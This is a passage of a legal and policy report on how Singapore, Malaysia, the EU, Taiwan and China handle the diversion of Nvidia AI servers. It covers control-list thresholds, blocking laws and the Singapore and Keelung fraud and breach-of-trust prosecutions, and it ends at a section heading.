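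Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*, which became the Strategic Trade Act that year, has a similar structure but heavier penalties. Its catch-all covers "unlisted items" that may be used in a "restricted activity", which the Malaysian trade ministry, MITI, defines as supporting weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealing with people who do. Malaysia's definition of transit is wider than Singapore's because it includes goods that leave on a different ship or aircraft from the one that brought them. But in its answers to traders' questions, MITI says the Act does not control imports. The position changed in July 2025, when Malaysia introduced a permit rule for AI chips.

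The EU's Regulation 2021/821 has the widest catch-all of the three. According to the text published by the compliance company Respectus (2024), it covers weapons of mass destruction, parts for illegally exported military goods, and "military end-use" in a country under an arms embargo. It is doubtful that the arms embargo European leaders declared on China in 1989 qualifies, because the Regulation covers only embargoes imposed by a Council decision or common position, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council. Military end-use is also defined narrowly, chiefly as building goods into listed military items or using equipment to develop or make them. A server in a civilian data centre is hard to fit into that definition, even if the Chinese army rents time on it.

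EU countries may go further, and have done so unevenly, according to an information note in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Sixteen of the 27 require a permit if the exporter merely has grounds to suspect a forbidden use, although Belgium does so only in part of the country. Seventeen, again counting Belgium, can stop unlisted goods in transit, and 15 have extended their brokering controls to unlisted goods. Germany has done none of these things. All these extensions still depend on the uses named in the Regulation, so they don't add a new kind of forbidden customer. A separate provision, which EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarises, lets a member state control any unlisted item for reasons of public security. A government could use it to adopt its own AI chip rule without waiting for the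 other 26.

| | Singapore | Malaysia before July 2025 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Permit to export | Permit to export | Permit to export |
| Unlisted goods | Only for weapons of mass destruction | Only for weapons of mass destruction | Also for some military uses in embargoed countries |
| Passing through | Permit for some listed goods, long stays or weapons uses | Permit for listed goods, even if they change aircraft | Authorities may stop listed goods meant for a forbidden use |
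| Resale inside the country | Not covered | Not covered | Mostly not covered |

### Why the Wassenaar list has no entry for AI chips

Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and China are not members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but many non-members base their own control lists on the Wassenaar list. If the US entries for AI chips were on that list, Singapore would probably have copied them.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can add an item to its control lists only by consensus, and the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists both the United States and Russia among the 42 members. Russia has little reason to approve new limits on technology that most of the other members already refuse to sell it. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that Moscow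 has used its veto to prevent new controls. At the 2025 meeting, members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, but the published statement does not mention AI chips.

Russia's veto is one of several obstacles to controlling these chips through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members agreed in its founding document not to direct it against any state or group of states, but the US chip rules openly target China. Each government also decides for itself which exports of listed goods to license, so another member could list the H100 and still approve its sale to Shenzhen. Washington has changed its chip thresholds repeatedly since 2022, while Wassenaar members revise their list once a year.

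Copying control lists also takes time. The EU's November 2025 list included changes the Wassenaar members had agreed in December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Singapore adopted the EU's 2024 list in December 2025. At that pace, a chip the members listed in December 2026 would reach Singapore's list in late 2028, when buyers would already want a newer chip.

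Some governments no longer wait for multilateral agreement before adding export controls. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that the EU's November 2025 update includes a "500 series" of entries that the multilateral groups had not agreed. They cover quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing circuits, the best known of which is the field-programmable logic device, a chip whose circuits the buyer can rearrange. A company exporting AI hardware from Rotterdam now has to check these entries as well as the ones taken from Wassenaar, but they do not apply to a sale from Singapore or Penang.

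### Whether an older entry already covers AI servers

Ordinary control lists mostly ignore AI hardware, but entry 4A003, which comes from the Wassenaar list, covers fast digital computers of any kind. Singapore's list, the *Strategic Goods (Control) Order 2025* (2025), applies the entry to computers with an "Adjusted Peak Performance" (APP) of more than 70 weighted teraFLOPS (WT). APP counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, the high precision that weather forecasting and nuclear simulation need, while AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer.

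For a computer with identical processors, the formula reduces to:

APP = weight × number of processors × speed of each in 64-bit arithmetic

The weight is 0.9 for a "vector processor", which performs the same operation on a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for anything else. NVIDIA's datasheet gives 34 teraFLOPS of 64-bit arithmetic for the version of the H100 used in eight-chip servers. So for one chip and for eight:

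0.9 × 1 × 34 = 30.6 WT

0.9 × 8 × 34 = 244.8 WT

A single H100 is well under the limit, but an eight-chip server scores more than three times the limit. An exporter could dispute the weight used in that score, because the definition of a vector processor requires registers with at least 64 elements and Nvidia's chips work on threads in groups of 32. The eight-chip server would still be over the limit with the lower weight, at 81.6 WT. The argument would succeed for a server with four H100s, which scores 122.4 WT with the higher weight and 40.8 WT with the lower one.

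A better argument is that the chips should not be added together at all. The rules add up processors that share memory, meaning that each can reach any part of the memory through hardware alone, but not processors that communicate over a local network or ordinary input and output connections. Nvidia's eight-chip boards link the chips through NVLink, a fast connection that lets one chip read another's memory directly, which looks very much like shared memory. An exporter might answer that software has to set up the connection first, or that the chips cannot reach all the memory in the server. No court is known to have decided the point. If the chips were counted separately, even an eight-chip server would be under the limit.

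Newer chips give uneven results. The table uses the 64-bit speeds that NVIDIA publishes for its eight-chip boards, with the H100 added for comparison. The figure for Rubin, NVIDIA's newest design, is preliminary.

| Board with eight chips | 64-bit teraFLOPS | APP at weight 0.9 | APP at weight 0.3 | Over 70 WT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 272 | 244.8 | 81.6 | Yes |
| B200 | 296 | 266.4 | 88.8 | Yes |
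| B300 | 10 | 9.0 | 3.0 | No |
| Rubin | 265 | 238.5 | 79.5 | Yes |

The B300 is the later and better AI chip of the two Blackwell models. Its eight-chip board does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast as the B200's, and each B300 scores 54,000 on the US measure of total processing performance, more than 11 times the threshold for the strictest class. Nvidia achieved this partly by dropping most of the chip's 64-bit circuits. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, lists 1.39 teraFLOPS of 64-bit performance per chip, against 40 for the B200. A B300 server is therefore an ordinary computer under entry 4A003. B300 systems come near the limit only at a much larger scale. A rack of 72 linked B300s would score about 90 WT at the higher weight and 30 WT at the lower.

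Anyone who sends an eight-chip H100 server from a Singapore warehouse to Shenzhen without a Singapore permit has probably committed an offence under Singapore law. For a server worth S$400,000, the fine could reach S$1.2 million. The offence does not depend on the EAR, so a US licence for the sale would not excuse it, and a trader with a Singapore permit but no US licence would have committed no offence in Singapore.

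Entry 4A003, however, covers neither loose H100s nor B300 servers. It also does not apply when the goods go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia and only the invoice passes through Singapore, because the Act defines an export as taking goods out of Singapore. Malaysia's list also follows the EU's, so the same calculation probably holds there. Yet when Malaysia introduced permits for AI chips in July 2025, it used its powers over unlisted items, which suggests officials did not think the existing list covered the chips adequately.

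### One shipment under local law

In the hypothetical shipment used earlier, a Singapore firm lies to a Taiwanese manufacturer about who will use a server with eight H100s. The server goes to a trading company in Kuala Lumpur, whose director relabels the boxes and flies them to Shenzhen via Bangkok. In May 2025, before Malaysia's permit rule, this scheme would have broken US law several times over, but its position under local law would have been quite different.

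In Singapore, the firm ordered goods that never entered the country, so it exported nothing. It arranged a sale between two foreign countries, but the brokering rules did not cover servers. It could be prosecuted only for lying to the manufacturer, which may have been fraud.

The trading company did not break Malaysia's strategic trade rules by importing and storing the server, although US law forbade the storage because the director already knew about the buyer in Shenzhen. If the director had then sold the server to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, Malaysian law would not have required a permit.

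The flight to Shenzhen was an export, so if entry 4A003 covers the server, the director needed a Malaysian permit and committed an offence by not getting one. If the server held only two H100s, which together score at most 61.2 WT, it was unlisted, and the director needed no permit unless the buyer was working on weapons of mass destruction. In either case, if the director used the new labels to describe the cargo falsely to Malaysian customs, that was an offence. A director who exported the unlisted server and honestly declared it as "two-GPU server, Shenzhen" would have broken American law but not Malaysian law.

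The server only changed planes in Bangkok. Thailand's 2019 law on sensitive goods, like its neighbours' laws, is about weapons of mass destruction, so Thai officers would have had no obvious reason to hold the server.

### Why governments leave the gap open

Parliaments could change all this quickly, as Malaysia later showed with its permit rule. Governments have had several reasons not to.

The most obvious reason is trade. Singapore's imports and exports together are worth about three times its annual output, and its port handles more than 40 million standard containers a year. A hub that examined every cargo would soon lose business to another. This is partly why the transit rules are light, and why they have a time limit of 21 or 45 days instead of a general duty to get a permit.

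China has also been Malaysia's largest trading partner since 2009. When Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025 that included cooperation on export controls, China's commerce ministry publicly objected to parts of it. Singapore deals with the same problem through careful wording. In April 2025 its trade ministry and customs service issued a *Joint Advisory* on chips, which Singapore Customs (2025) sent to traders. The advisory refers to "several countries" that have imposed "unilateral" controls, without naming them. It asks companies to take those controls into account and adds that this "applies to all our trading partners", which would include China.

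The advisory creates no offence. It promises action only "in accordance with Singapore's laws", against companies that use fraud or dishonesty to evade controls. A company that openly sold B300 servers to China would be ignoring the government's advice, but prosecutors would have nothing to charge it with. Reed Smith, in *Singapore targets businesses and individuals violating or circumventing other countries' export controls*, takes the advisory to mean that the authorities expect companies to comply with foreign controls as well as Singapore's own. That reading fits the advisory's tone, and a cautious company should probably act on it.

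Another reason is sovereignty. Malaysian ministers have long held that the country recognises UN Security Council sanctions but not those of individual states. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, repeated this in May 2024 to US Treasury officials who were concerned about Iranian oil. The argument has some force, since a government that enforced American law by default would give Congress a say over its ports. It is less convincing as a general objection to extraterritorial rules, because Malaysia's own 2010 Act has a clause on "extra-territorial application".

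Enforcement would also be expensive. In March 2025 the Malaysian trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that this was harder than it sounded. Customs officers would have to know which chips were inside a sealed server, who really owned the buyer and whether the stated data centre existed. Malaysia would pay for these checks, while the security benefit would go mainly to the United States.

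Some governments doubt that US export controls are really about security. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Malaysian officials could reasonably ask why their police should pursue people for smuggling a chip that the US would let Nvidia sell to China for a share of the revenue. Licensing does give BIS control over such sales, but the revenue share makes it much harder to believe that security is the motive.

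Governments also have reasons to help the United States. Singapore's advisory mentions the city's reputation as a technology hub and "continued access to leading edge technology for legitimate companies". Access has become a stronger reason since the November 2026 rule, which makes licences depend partly on a country's cooperation. In May 2024 Microsoft and Google each announced investments of about $2 billion in Malaysia, and data centre projects like these depend on a steady supply of American chips. A government may also object to being lied to, whatever it thinks of US policy. These reasons explain why Singapore and Malaysia now cooperate more with Washington in practice, while still refusing to enforce American law as such.

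### Laws against complying

A few governments have gone beyond refusing to help and passed blocking laws, which forbid or penalise compliance with certain foreign sanctions or export rules. Britain passed one, the Protection of Trading Interests Act, in 1980. Two years later, the trade secretary used it to order four companies in Britain, including the turbine maker John Brown, not to comply with US controls on the Soviet gas pipeline, which the US had imposed by amending the EAR.

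The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 does not cover the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws named in its annex, stops EU courts from recognising judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover their losses, but the annex lists only US measures on Cuba and Iran. A Dutch distributor that refuses to sell a server to a Chinese customer because of US rules therefore does not break the Statute. The European Commission can propose additions, as it did in 2018 when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. Adding the chip rules would put the EU in an odd position, however, because the Netherlands itself restricts exports of chipmaking machines, and the EU's own control list now includes items that Russia would have vetoed in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

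### China

China has the broadest set of blocking rules. In January 2021 its commerce ministry issued rules against foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. Companies must report such obstacles within 30 days, and the ministry can then forbid them to comply with the foreign law. Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in June 2021, bars any organisation or individual from carrying out or helping with "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets the victims sue in Chinese courts. The State Council added detailed regulations in March 2025, and a revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since March 2026, strengthened the government's powers to retaliate.

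An export control is arguably not a discriminatory measure of this kind, since the EAR also apply to other countries. But the commerce ministry's warning after the American guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips in May 2025 shows that it is willing to treat one as such. If a server maker with a factory in Shenzhen supplies a listed Chinese company, BIS may therefore penalise it, and if it refuses and cites US law, the customer may sue. Companies often reduce the risk by citing commercial reasons instead.

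China has enforced these rules cautiously, at least against companies it needs. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in September 2020 to comply with the US foreign direct product rule, and it still runs factories in Shanghai and Nanjing. A small trading company in Kuala Lumpur with no assets in China faces even less risk from a Chinese lawsuit.

A buyer in Shenzhen who receives a diverted server breaks no Chinese export law, because China's Export Control Law governs what leaves the country. Chips and servers generally enter China free of duty under a World Trade Organization agreement, so the buyer meets customs obligations by declaring the server and paying 13% value added tax, which is about $39,000 on a $300,000 server. A buyer who brings the server in undeclared can face a Chinese smuggling charge for evading the tax.

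Chinese customs has nevertheless stopped Nvidia chips for its own reasons. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that officers at major ports had begun checking chip shipments closely. They first checked that Chinese companies had stopped ordering the chips Nvidia designed for China, which regulators had told them to avoid, and then widened the checks to other advanced chips. Before then, customs had rarely interfered as long as importers paid what they owed, according to the newspaper. In January 2026, Reuters reported that customs agents had been told not to let in the H200, which Washington had just agreed to license. Later that month, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for several large technology companies.

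China's checks can catch the same hardware that BIS is looking for, but Beijing uses them to push Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and it can relax them whenever those chips fall short. A smuggler caught in Shenzhen may lose the server and owe a fine, but the US government has no part in the case.

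## Prosecuting false statements instead: Singapore and Taiwan

A company that wants AI servers usually has to tell the supplier who will use them and where. Suppliers ask because BIS can penalise them if they ignore warning signs. A buyer who plans to divert them therefore has to lie, and lying to obtain goods is a crime in most countries, including many that do not punish sending the servers to China.

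Prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan have brought cases over Nvidia servers without enforcing American law. They charge people with deceiving a supplier, falsifying documents or betraying an employer, so the judge does not have to decide whether anyone broke the EAR. The cases still depend indirectly on the American rules, because buyers would otherwise have had little reason to lie when suppliers questioned them, and suppliers would have had little reason to ask.

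### Singapore's stated policy

Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament on 18 February 2025, nine days before the first charges, that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But he said it did not condone firms "deliberately using their association with Singapore" to get round those controls. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*, a local law firm's account, quotes the statement.

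*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, a Ministry of Home Affairs press release of 12 November 2026, repeats the policy but defines the conduct it condemns more narrowly, as evading foreign controls "through fraud or dishonest practices". This wording is a better guide to who will face charges.

### What prosecutors must prove

Singapore's main weapon is section 424A of the Penal Code, which Parliament passed in 2019 and which took effect in January 2020. It covers several kinds of fraud. For fraud by false representation, prosecutors must prove that:

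- the defendant made a representation, which can be a promise or a statement about someone's intentions
- it was untrue or misleading
- the defendant knew that it was, or might be, untrue or misleading
- the defendant acted fraudulently or dishonestly.

The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, a fine, or both.

The Penal Code defines "fraudulently" as acting with intent to deceive someone and, through the deception, to gain an advantage or cause a detriment. In a server sale, the advantage is a server that the supplier would otherwise have refused to sell. The supplier need not lose money, so a buyer could be guilty even if Dell, for example, received the full price on time.

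Singapore's older offence of cheating requires proof that the victim handed over property because of a lie. The offence under section 424A, which resembles Britain's Fraud Act 2006, depends on what the defendant intended. Prosecutors therefore need not show that a Dell manager believed the buyer, though evidence that Dell would have refused the order helps explain why the buyer lied.

The offence suits Singapore's role as a billing hub, because someone who emails a supplier a false statement from a Singapore office has acted in Singapore, wherever the servers are.

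Singapore's Customs Act punishes a different false statement, an incorrect customs declaration, with up to 12 months in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum fine is S$10,000 or the amount of duty and tax at stake, whichever is higher. The fine is small compared with the price of an AI server, and the offence applies only when goods pass through Singapore. An exporter who declares Malaysia as the destination may also say that nobody in Singapore knew the goods were going any further.

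### The Singapore server case

In February 2025 the Singapore police and Singapore Customs began investigating several companies that had bought servers. On 27 February prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive of Aperia, a group of technology companies, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national linked to another Singapore company, Luxuriate Your Life.

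K Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, told reporters on 3 March that the suspects had allegedly misled suppliers about who would use servers made by Dell and Super Micro, which went from Singapore to Malaysia. He said the authorities believed the servers might contain Nvidia chips but did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination, and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information. He described the investigation as independent, prompted by an anonymous tip-off and not by a request from another country (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*).

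American officials were already investigating whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through third parties in Singapore, but Shanmugam did not link the case to DeepSeek or to any Chinese buyer. The charges do not depend on such a link, because if Aperia told a supplier that it would be the end user and knew that it would not, the statement was false wherever the servers went.

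Prosecutors filed more charges on 6 March, and a week later they told the court that the alleged offences involved more than US$390 million. According to Chambers, about US$250 million of this related to allegations that Woon and Wei had misled Dell and Super Micro in 2024. The remaining US$140 million or so presumably related to Li's purchases. The judge set bail at between S$600,000 and S$1 million.

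The authorities have not published the number of servers. An eight-chip H100 server costs roughly US$300,000, so US$390 million would buy about 1,300 of them. This is only a rough guide, since the servers' models and prices are not public either.

Prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, with fraud in April 2026. On 1 July they charged Luxuriate Your Life and three Aperia firms with false representation. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) describes the allegations at that point. Wei, Lim and Woon allegedly conspired from November 2023 to February 2025 to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li allegedly told Super Micro twice in November 2023 that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others. Li is also charged with fraudulent trading, which means running a business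 for a fraudulent purpose.

Prosecutors also charged Lim, Woon and Wei with money laundering. Lim and Woon are each accused of acquiring about S$1.2 million in their personal bank accounts, of which about S$1 million allegedly came from crime. Police seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the owner of a bungalow worth about S$55 million from selling it, a kind of order that can hurt a defendant long before trial.

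Wei pleaded not guilty in July (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). On 12 November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, 34. One is for acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). The Ministry of Home Affairs published its press release the same day.

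By early December 2026 no court had tried any of these charges. One likely dispute is over what "end user" means. A company that owns servers, keeps them in a Malaysian data centre and rents out their computing power could reasonably call itself the end user, but one that resells them on arrival could not. Prosecutors may therefore need records from Malaysia to prove that a statement made in Singapore was false. Police closed a related inquiry into Alice Huang, the former head of the Singapore company Megaspeed, for lack of evidence.

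None of the charges reported against the first four defendants is under Singapore's strategic goods law, although that law's entry for fast computers probably covers an eight-chip H100 server. One possible reason is that the goods were only passing through Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs says servers in the investigation travelled through Singapore to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market", and few goods in transit need a permit. Charging fraud also lets prosecutors avoid arguing over how to add up the chips' speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

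### The Keelung indictment

Taiwan opened its first criminal case over AI chip smuggling in May 2026. On 20 May, prosecutors in Keelung detained three people suspected of forging documents to export about 50 Super Micro servers, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan seeks to detain three in Nvidia chip smuggling crackdown*. The investigation soon extended to staff at Super Micro's and Nvidia's Taiwanese operations, and on 24 August prosecutors filed an indictment involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips.

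According to Focus Taiwan, buyers of these servers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, document the end user and end use, and agree not to resell. Large orders also required a site inspection. Prosecutors say the two people who ran Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server trader, saw a chance to profit from reselling. In February 2025 they arranged to control a company in Japan that they could use as a stopping point, and they also got Flying Tiger onto the whitelist.

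UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, a Taiwanese news report, describes what prosecutors allege happened next. A sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary told Flying Tiger how the checks worked, so that it could prepare its papers, and asked a manager at Nvidia's Taiwanese branch to secure an allocation of servers. The general manager of Albatron Technology, a distributor, had the company place the order and advance the money, which kept Super Micro from examining the source of Flying Tiger's funds. An employee of Chief Telecom, a data centre company, made it look as though Flying Tiger was renting a working server room.

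On 8 September 2025 Flying Tiger's general manager completed a declaration for Super Micro, naming Flying Tiger as the end user and Taiwan as the place of installation. In the declaration, the manager also promised not to export the servers to parties under US sanctions and acknowledged that US export controls applied.

Two days later, several of the alleged conspirators took part in the site inspection, along with Nvidia and Super Micro staff who knew nothing of the plan. Flying Tiger presented a price quotation as its lease. The room did not have enough power or bandwidth for the order. A B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. The Nvidia manager still emailed senior staff that the checks were complete and asked them to approve the sale.

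Super Micro delivered the servers in batches of 2, 64 and 64. Flying Tiger's original buyer could not pay, so Albatron's general manager found Flying Tiger a customer in China. A second Super Micro sales manager noticed where the servers were going and took a share of the profits instead of reporting it.

| 2026 | Servers | Alleged route |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Taiwan to China |
| 30 January | 26 | Taiwan to Indonesia to China |
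| February | 24 | Taiwan to Indonesia to China |
| By April | 8 | Taiwan to Japan to Hong Kong to China |
| By May | 56 | Declared for Japan, stopped in Taiwan |

Prosecutors say the first 74 servers all reached customers in China. Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, a Singapore newspaper's summary of their press release, puts the profit at US$21,205,531 after the cost of the servers. That is about US$287,000 per server, roughly the price of an H100 server. The two Super Micro managers received bonuses of only about US$63,000 and US$84,000.

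Prosecutors treat the Nvidia manager as the central figure because the order could not go ahead without Nvidia's approval. They say the manager hid that Flying Tiger lacked the money and that Chinese companies were paying. Nvidia said in a statement, reported by World Journal's *Nvidia員工涉轉賣高階伺服器 基檢：無官員關切*, that it had investigated thoroughly and found no sign that its employee knew of the alleged diversion by people at other companies. If a court accepts this account, the manager was one of the people the buyers deceived, and the charge against the manager would fail even if the charges against the others succeed.

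### Eight defendants or nine

Reports give different numbers of defendants because the indictment covers two schemes. Eight people face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the servers. Prosecutors charged a ninth, the head of another company, only over the alleged siphoning of about NT$39 million from Albatron. Two of the eight, Albatron's general manager and the first Super Micro sales manager, also face charges over that money. The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China* is therefore correct, as are reports of eight defendants if they cover only the server scheme. The nine do not include the head of Flying Tiger, who has fled and for whom prosecutors have issued a wanted notice.

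Prosecutors asked for five years in prison for four of the eight defendants, including the Nvidia manager and both Super Micro managers. They asked for three years for the Chief Telecom employee and Flying Tiger's general manager, and 18 months for the trader who handled the exports. They recommended leniency for Albatron's general manager and the person charged only over the siphoned money, the two defendants who confessed to everything. No verdict had been reported by early December.

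Breach of trust is an unusual charge for a smuggling case. Under Taiwan's Criminal Code, it carries up to five years in prison for people who manage someone else's affairs and betray that duty for gain, causing the other party a loss. An employee of Nvidia or Super Micro easily fits this definition. A freight trader has no such duty to Nvidia, but Taiwanese courts can convict outsiders who join in, and may reduce their sentences.

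Because the offence requires a loss to the employer, prosecutors had to describe the harm in commercial terms. They said that Nvidia and Super Micro had suffered reputational damage and falls in their share prices. Taiwanese officials had also begun to inspect all exports of these products, so deliveries ran late and the companies had to compensate customers.

### Why Taiwan did not use its Foreign Trade Act

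Taiwan has an export control law, the Foreign Trade Act, but none of the nine is charged under it. The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) reports that prosecutors said exporting such chips to China is not a criminal offence in Taiwan, although the United States restricts it.

Article 13 of the Act requires a permit to export what Taiwan calls strategic high-tech commodities. Under article 27, violators can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$3 million, or lesser administrative sanctions such as fines and suspension of their right to trade, according to Law.asia's *A tougher regulatory framework is set to redefine how critical semiconductor technologies*. The criminal penalty for exporting without a permit applies to destinations the government has designated as "restricted areas", such as North Korea and Iran.

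Taiwan once treated China as a restricted area for all strategic goods. In 2012 the economics ministry drafted a change that would limit that status to certain chipmaking machines, such as lithography and etching equipment, according to *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012). Taiwanese legislators still describe the law as barring exports of manufacturing equipment to China but allowing exports of important chips. The 16 servers that allegedly flew straight from Taiwan to China therefore fell outside the five-year offence, even though nobody sent them through a third country to disguise the destination.

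However, when the trader tried to send the last 56 servers to Japan, customs officers became suspicious and demanded a strategic goods permit, so they evidently thought the Act could apply. Published accounts do not explain why. A B300 server is too slow at 64-bit arithmetic to count as a controlled computer under the international list that Taiwan broadly follows, so the officers may have relied on their powers over unlisted goods. Even so, an unlicensed export to Japan would normally bring only administrative sanctions, because Japan is not a restricted area.

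The permit requirement probably did more to stop the servers than the threat of a forgery charge. The trader applied for a permit with a false attachment pasted together from pages of Super Micro's website, and the scheme came to light before the trade authority had decided on the application. Customs had already let 74 servers leave, apparently without asking for a permit.

### Where the method fails

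Prosecutors can use fraud law against chip diversion only if someone asked a question and got a false answer. Suppose a data centre in Singapore goes bankrupt and its liquidator auctions forty B300 servers to anyone who can pay. A trader buys them, declares them accurately to customs and ships them to Shenzhen. B300 servers are not on Singapore's control list and the trader has lied to nobody, so prosecutors there would have no offence to charge.

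Section 424A is also hard to use when the seller knows the truth. The deception need not succeed, but prosecutors still have to identify someone the buyer meant to deceive. If a distributor tells a customer to write "Malaysia" on a form only to keep its paperwork in order, the customer is not trying to mislead the distributor. Prosecutors would have to find a victim further up the chain, such as the manufacturer, and show that the false form was meant to reach it. In Taiwan, where insiders at Nvidia and Super Micro allegedly helped, prosecutors avoided this problem by treating the two companies as victims of their own staff. That would not work for a small distributor whose sole owner is part of the scheme, because the owner cannot betray the company in the same way.

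A buyer who installs the servers as promised and resells them months later is also hard to convict, because a promise is false under section 424A only if, when making it, the buyer did not intend to keep it or knew it might be misleading.

This approach benefits suppliers because fraud law treats them as victims. BIS may impose a civil penalty on a server maker that ignored obvious warning signs, but a Singapore court trying the maker's customer for fraud has no reason to punish the maker. The authorities in Singapore and Taiwan have not publicly accused Nvidia or the server makers of wrongdoing.

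The punishment also has little to do with the danger that the controls are meant to prevent. If each of the 74 Taiwanese servers held eight chips, the usual number, Chinese customers received 592 B300s. Their total processing performance is about 32 million, equal to about 2,000 H100s and more than two and a half times the limit above which BIS now requires a licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies. Neither the chips' performance nor their destination is an element of breach of trust or forgery, so a court could convict on the same charges if the servers had gone to a video-game studio in Osaka. In Singapore, a judge sentencing for fraud would normally consider the sum involved and the victim's loss, but the suppliers appear to have been paid. A defence lawyer could argue that nobody lost money, and that alone makes a sentence near the maximum unlikely. Prosecutors would answer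 that the fraud damaged Singapore's standing as a trading hub, which is what the police and the Ministry of Home Affairs emphasise.

### The case for charging the lie

Fraud charges nevertheless have advantages. Singapore's 20-year maximum for fraud matches the American maximum for a wilful export violation, and a person who keeps the proceeds can also face money-laundering charges and lose property. Taiwanese prosecutors can seek heavy sentences too when they charge fraud itself. In a separate case in New Taipei, they indicted ten people in September 2026 for posing as Taiwan's state weapons developer since 2017 to buy controlled American chips, which they allegedly relabelled and sent to China. Prosecutors charged them with fraud, forgery and money laundering and want ten years for the alleged leader, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts 10 for alleged resale of US chips to China*.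 The chips came from Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, and prosecutors say they were for military equipment.

A fraud charge also lets the government avoid a foreign policy decision. Singapore does not have to say that AI chips are dangerous in Chinese hands, or publish a list that Beijing would read as aimed at China. It can say that it protects honest trade and would also prosecute someone who lied to a Chinese supplier. Fraud law has no technical thresholds, so it does not need updating when Nvidia releases a new chip.

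These arguments suit Singapore better than Taiwan. Singapore wants to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, and most of the chips it handles are there only on paper, a situation in which fraud charges work well. Taiwan makes the hardware and sends it abroad, so honest but unlicensed exports are a bigger gap in its law. It has also already taken a side by restricting exports to the Chinese chip companies Huawei and SMIC in 2025, a move Beijing condemned.

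Taiwanese officials have concluded that existing law is not enough. In October 2026 the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its control list, which would make sending them to China a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. He linked the plan to commitments in a trade agreement with the United States but gave no date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. His ministry has since said that the agreement includes keeping Taiwan's rules consistent with American ones, in particular the foreign direct product rule.

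Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* gives the penalty as up to five years in prison, a fine of about US$92,500, or both. Prosecutors are already seeking five years for the Nvidia manager, so listing the servers would not by itself lengthen sentences. It would mainly allow prosecutors to win a conviction without proving a false statement. They would instead have to prove that the defendant exported a listed server to China without a permit, so even an exporter with honest papers could go to prison.

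Some legislators have proposed going further with a new article that would expressly cover goods reaching China through a third country, with penalties of up to ten years in prison and fines of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, as UDN's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸？* reports. That wording fits the Keelung case, in which 58 of the 74 servers allegedly went through Indonesia or Japan. Under a simple ban on exports to China, defendants might be able to argue that they had exported only to Indonesia.

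The legislature's economics committee scheduled a public hearing for 2 November on the proposal. The ministry said it respected the legislators' initiative while it worked on its own list. In early December the ministry was still studying the wider controls and consulting companies, according to NOWnews' *美緊盯輝達晶片走私！經濟部：研議擴大高階晶片出口管制配套作法*.

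## National permit rules for AI chips: Malaysia and other transit countries

A government can make the shipment itself an offence, so that it does not have to prove someone lied. Malaysia tried this in July 2025, sixteen months before the United States began requiring its own licences for most AI chips going there. Malaysian officials say the rule requires a permit for all advanced American AI chips that leave the country. The legal text is narrower, and no court is known to have tested it.

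### From uncontrolled goods to a permit rule

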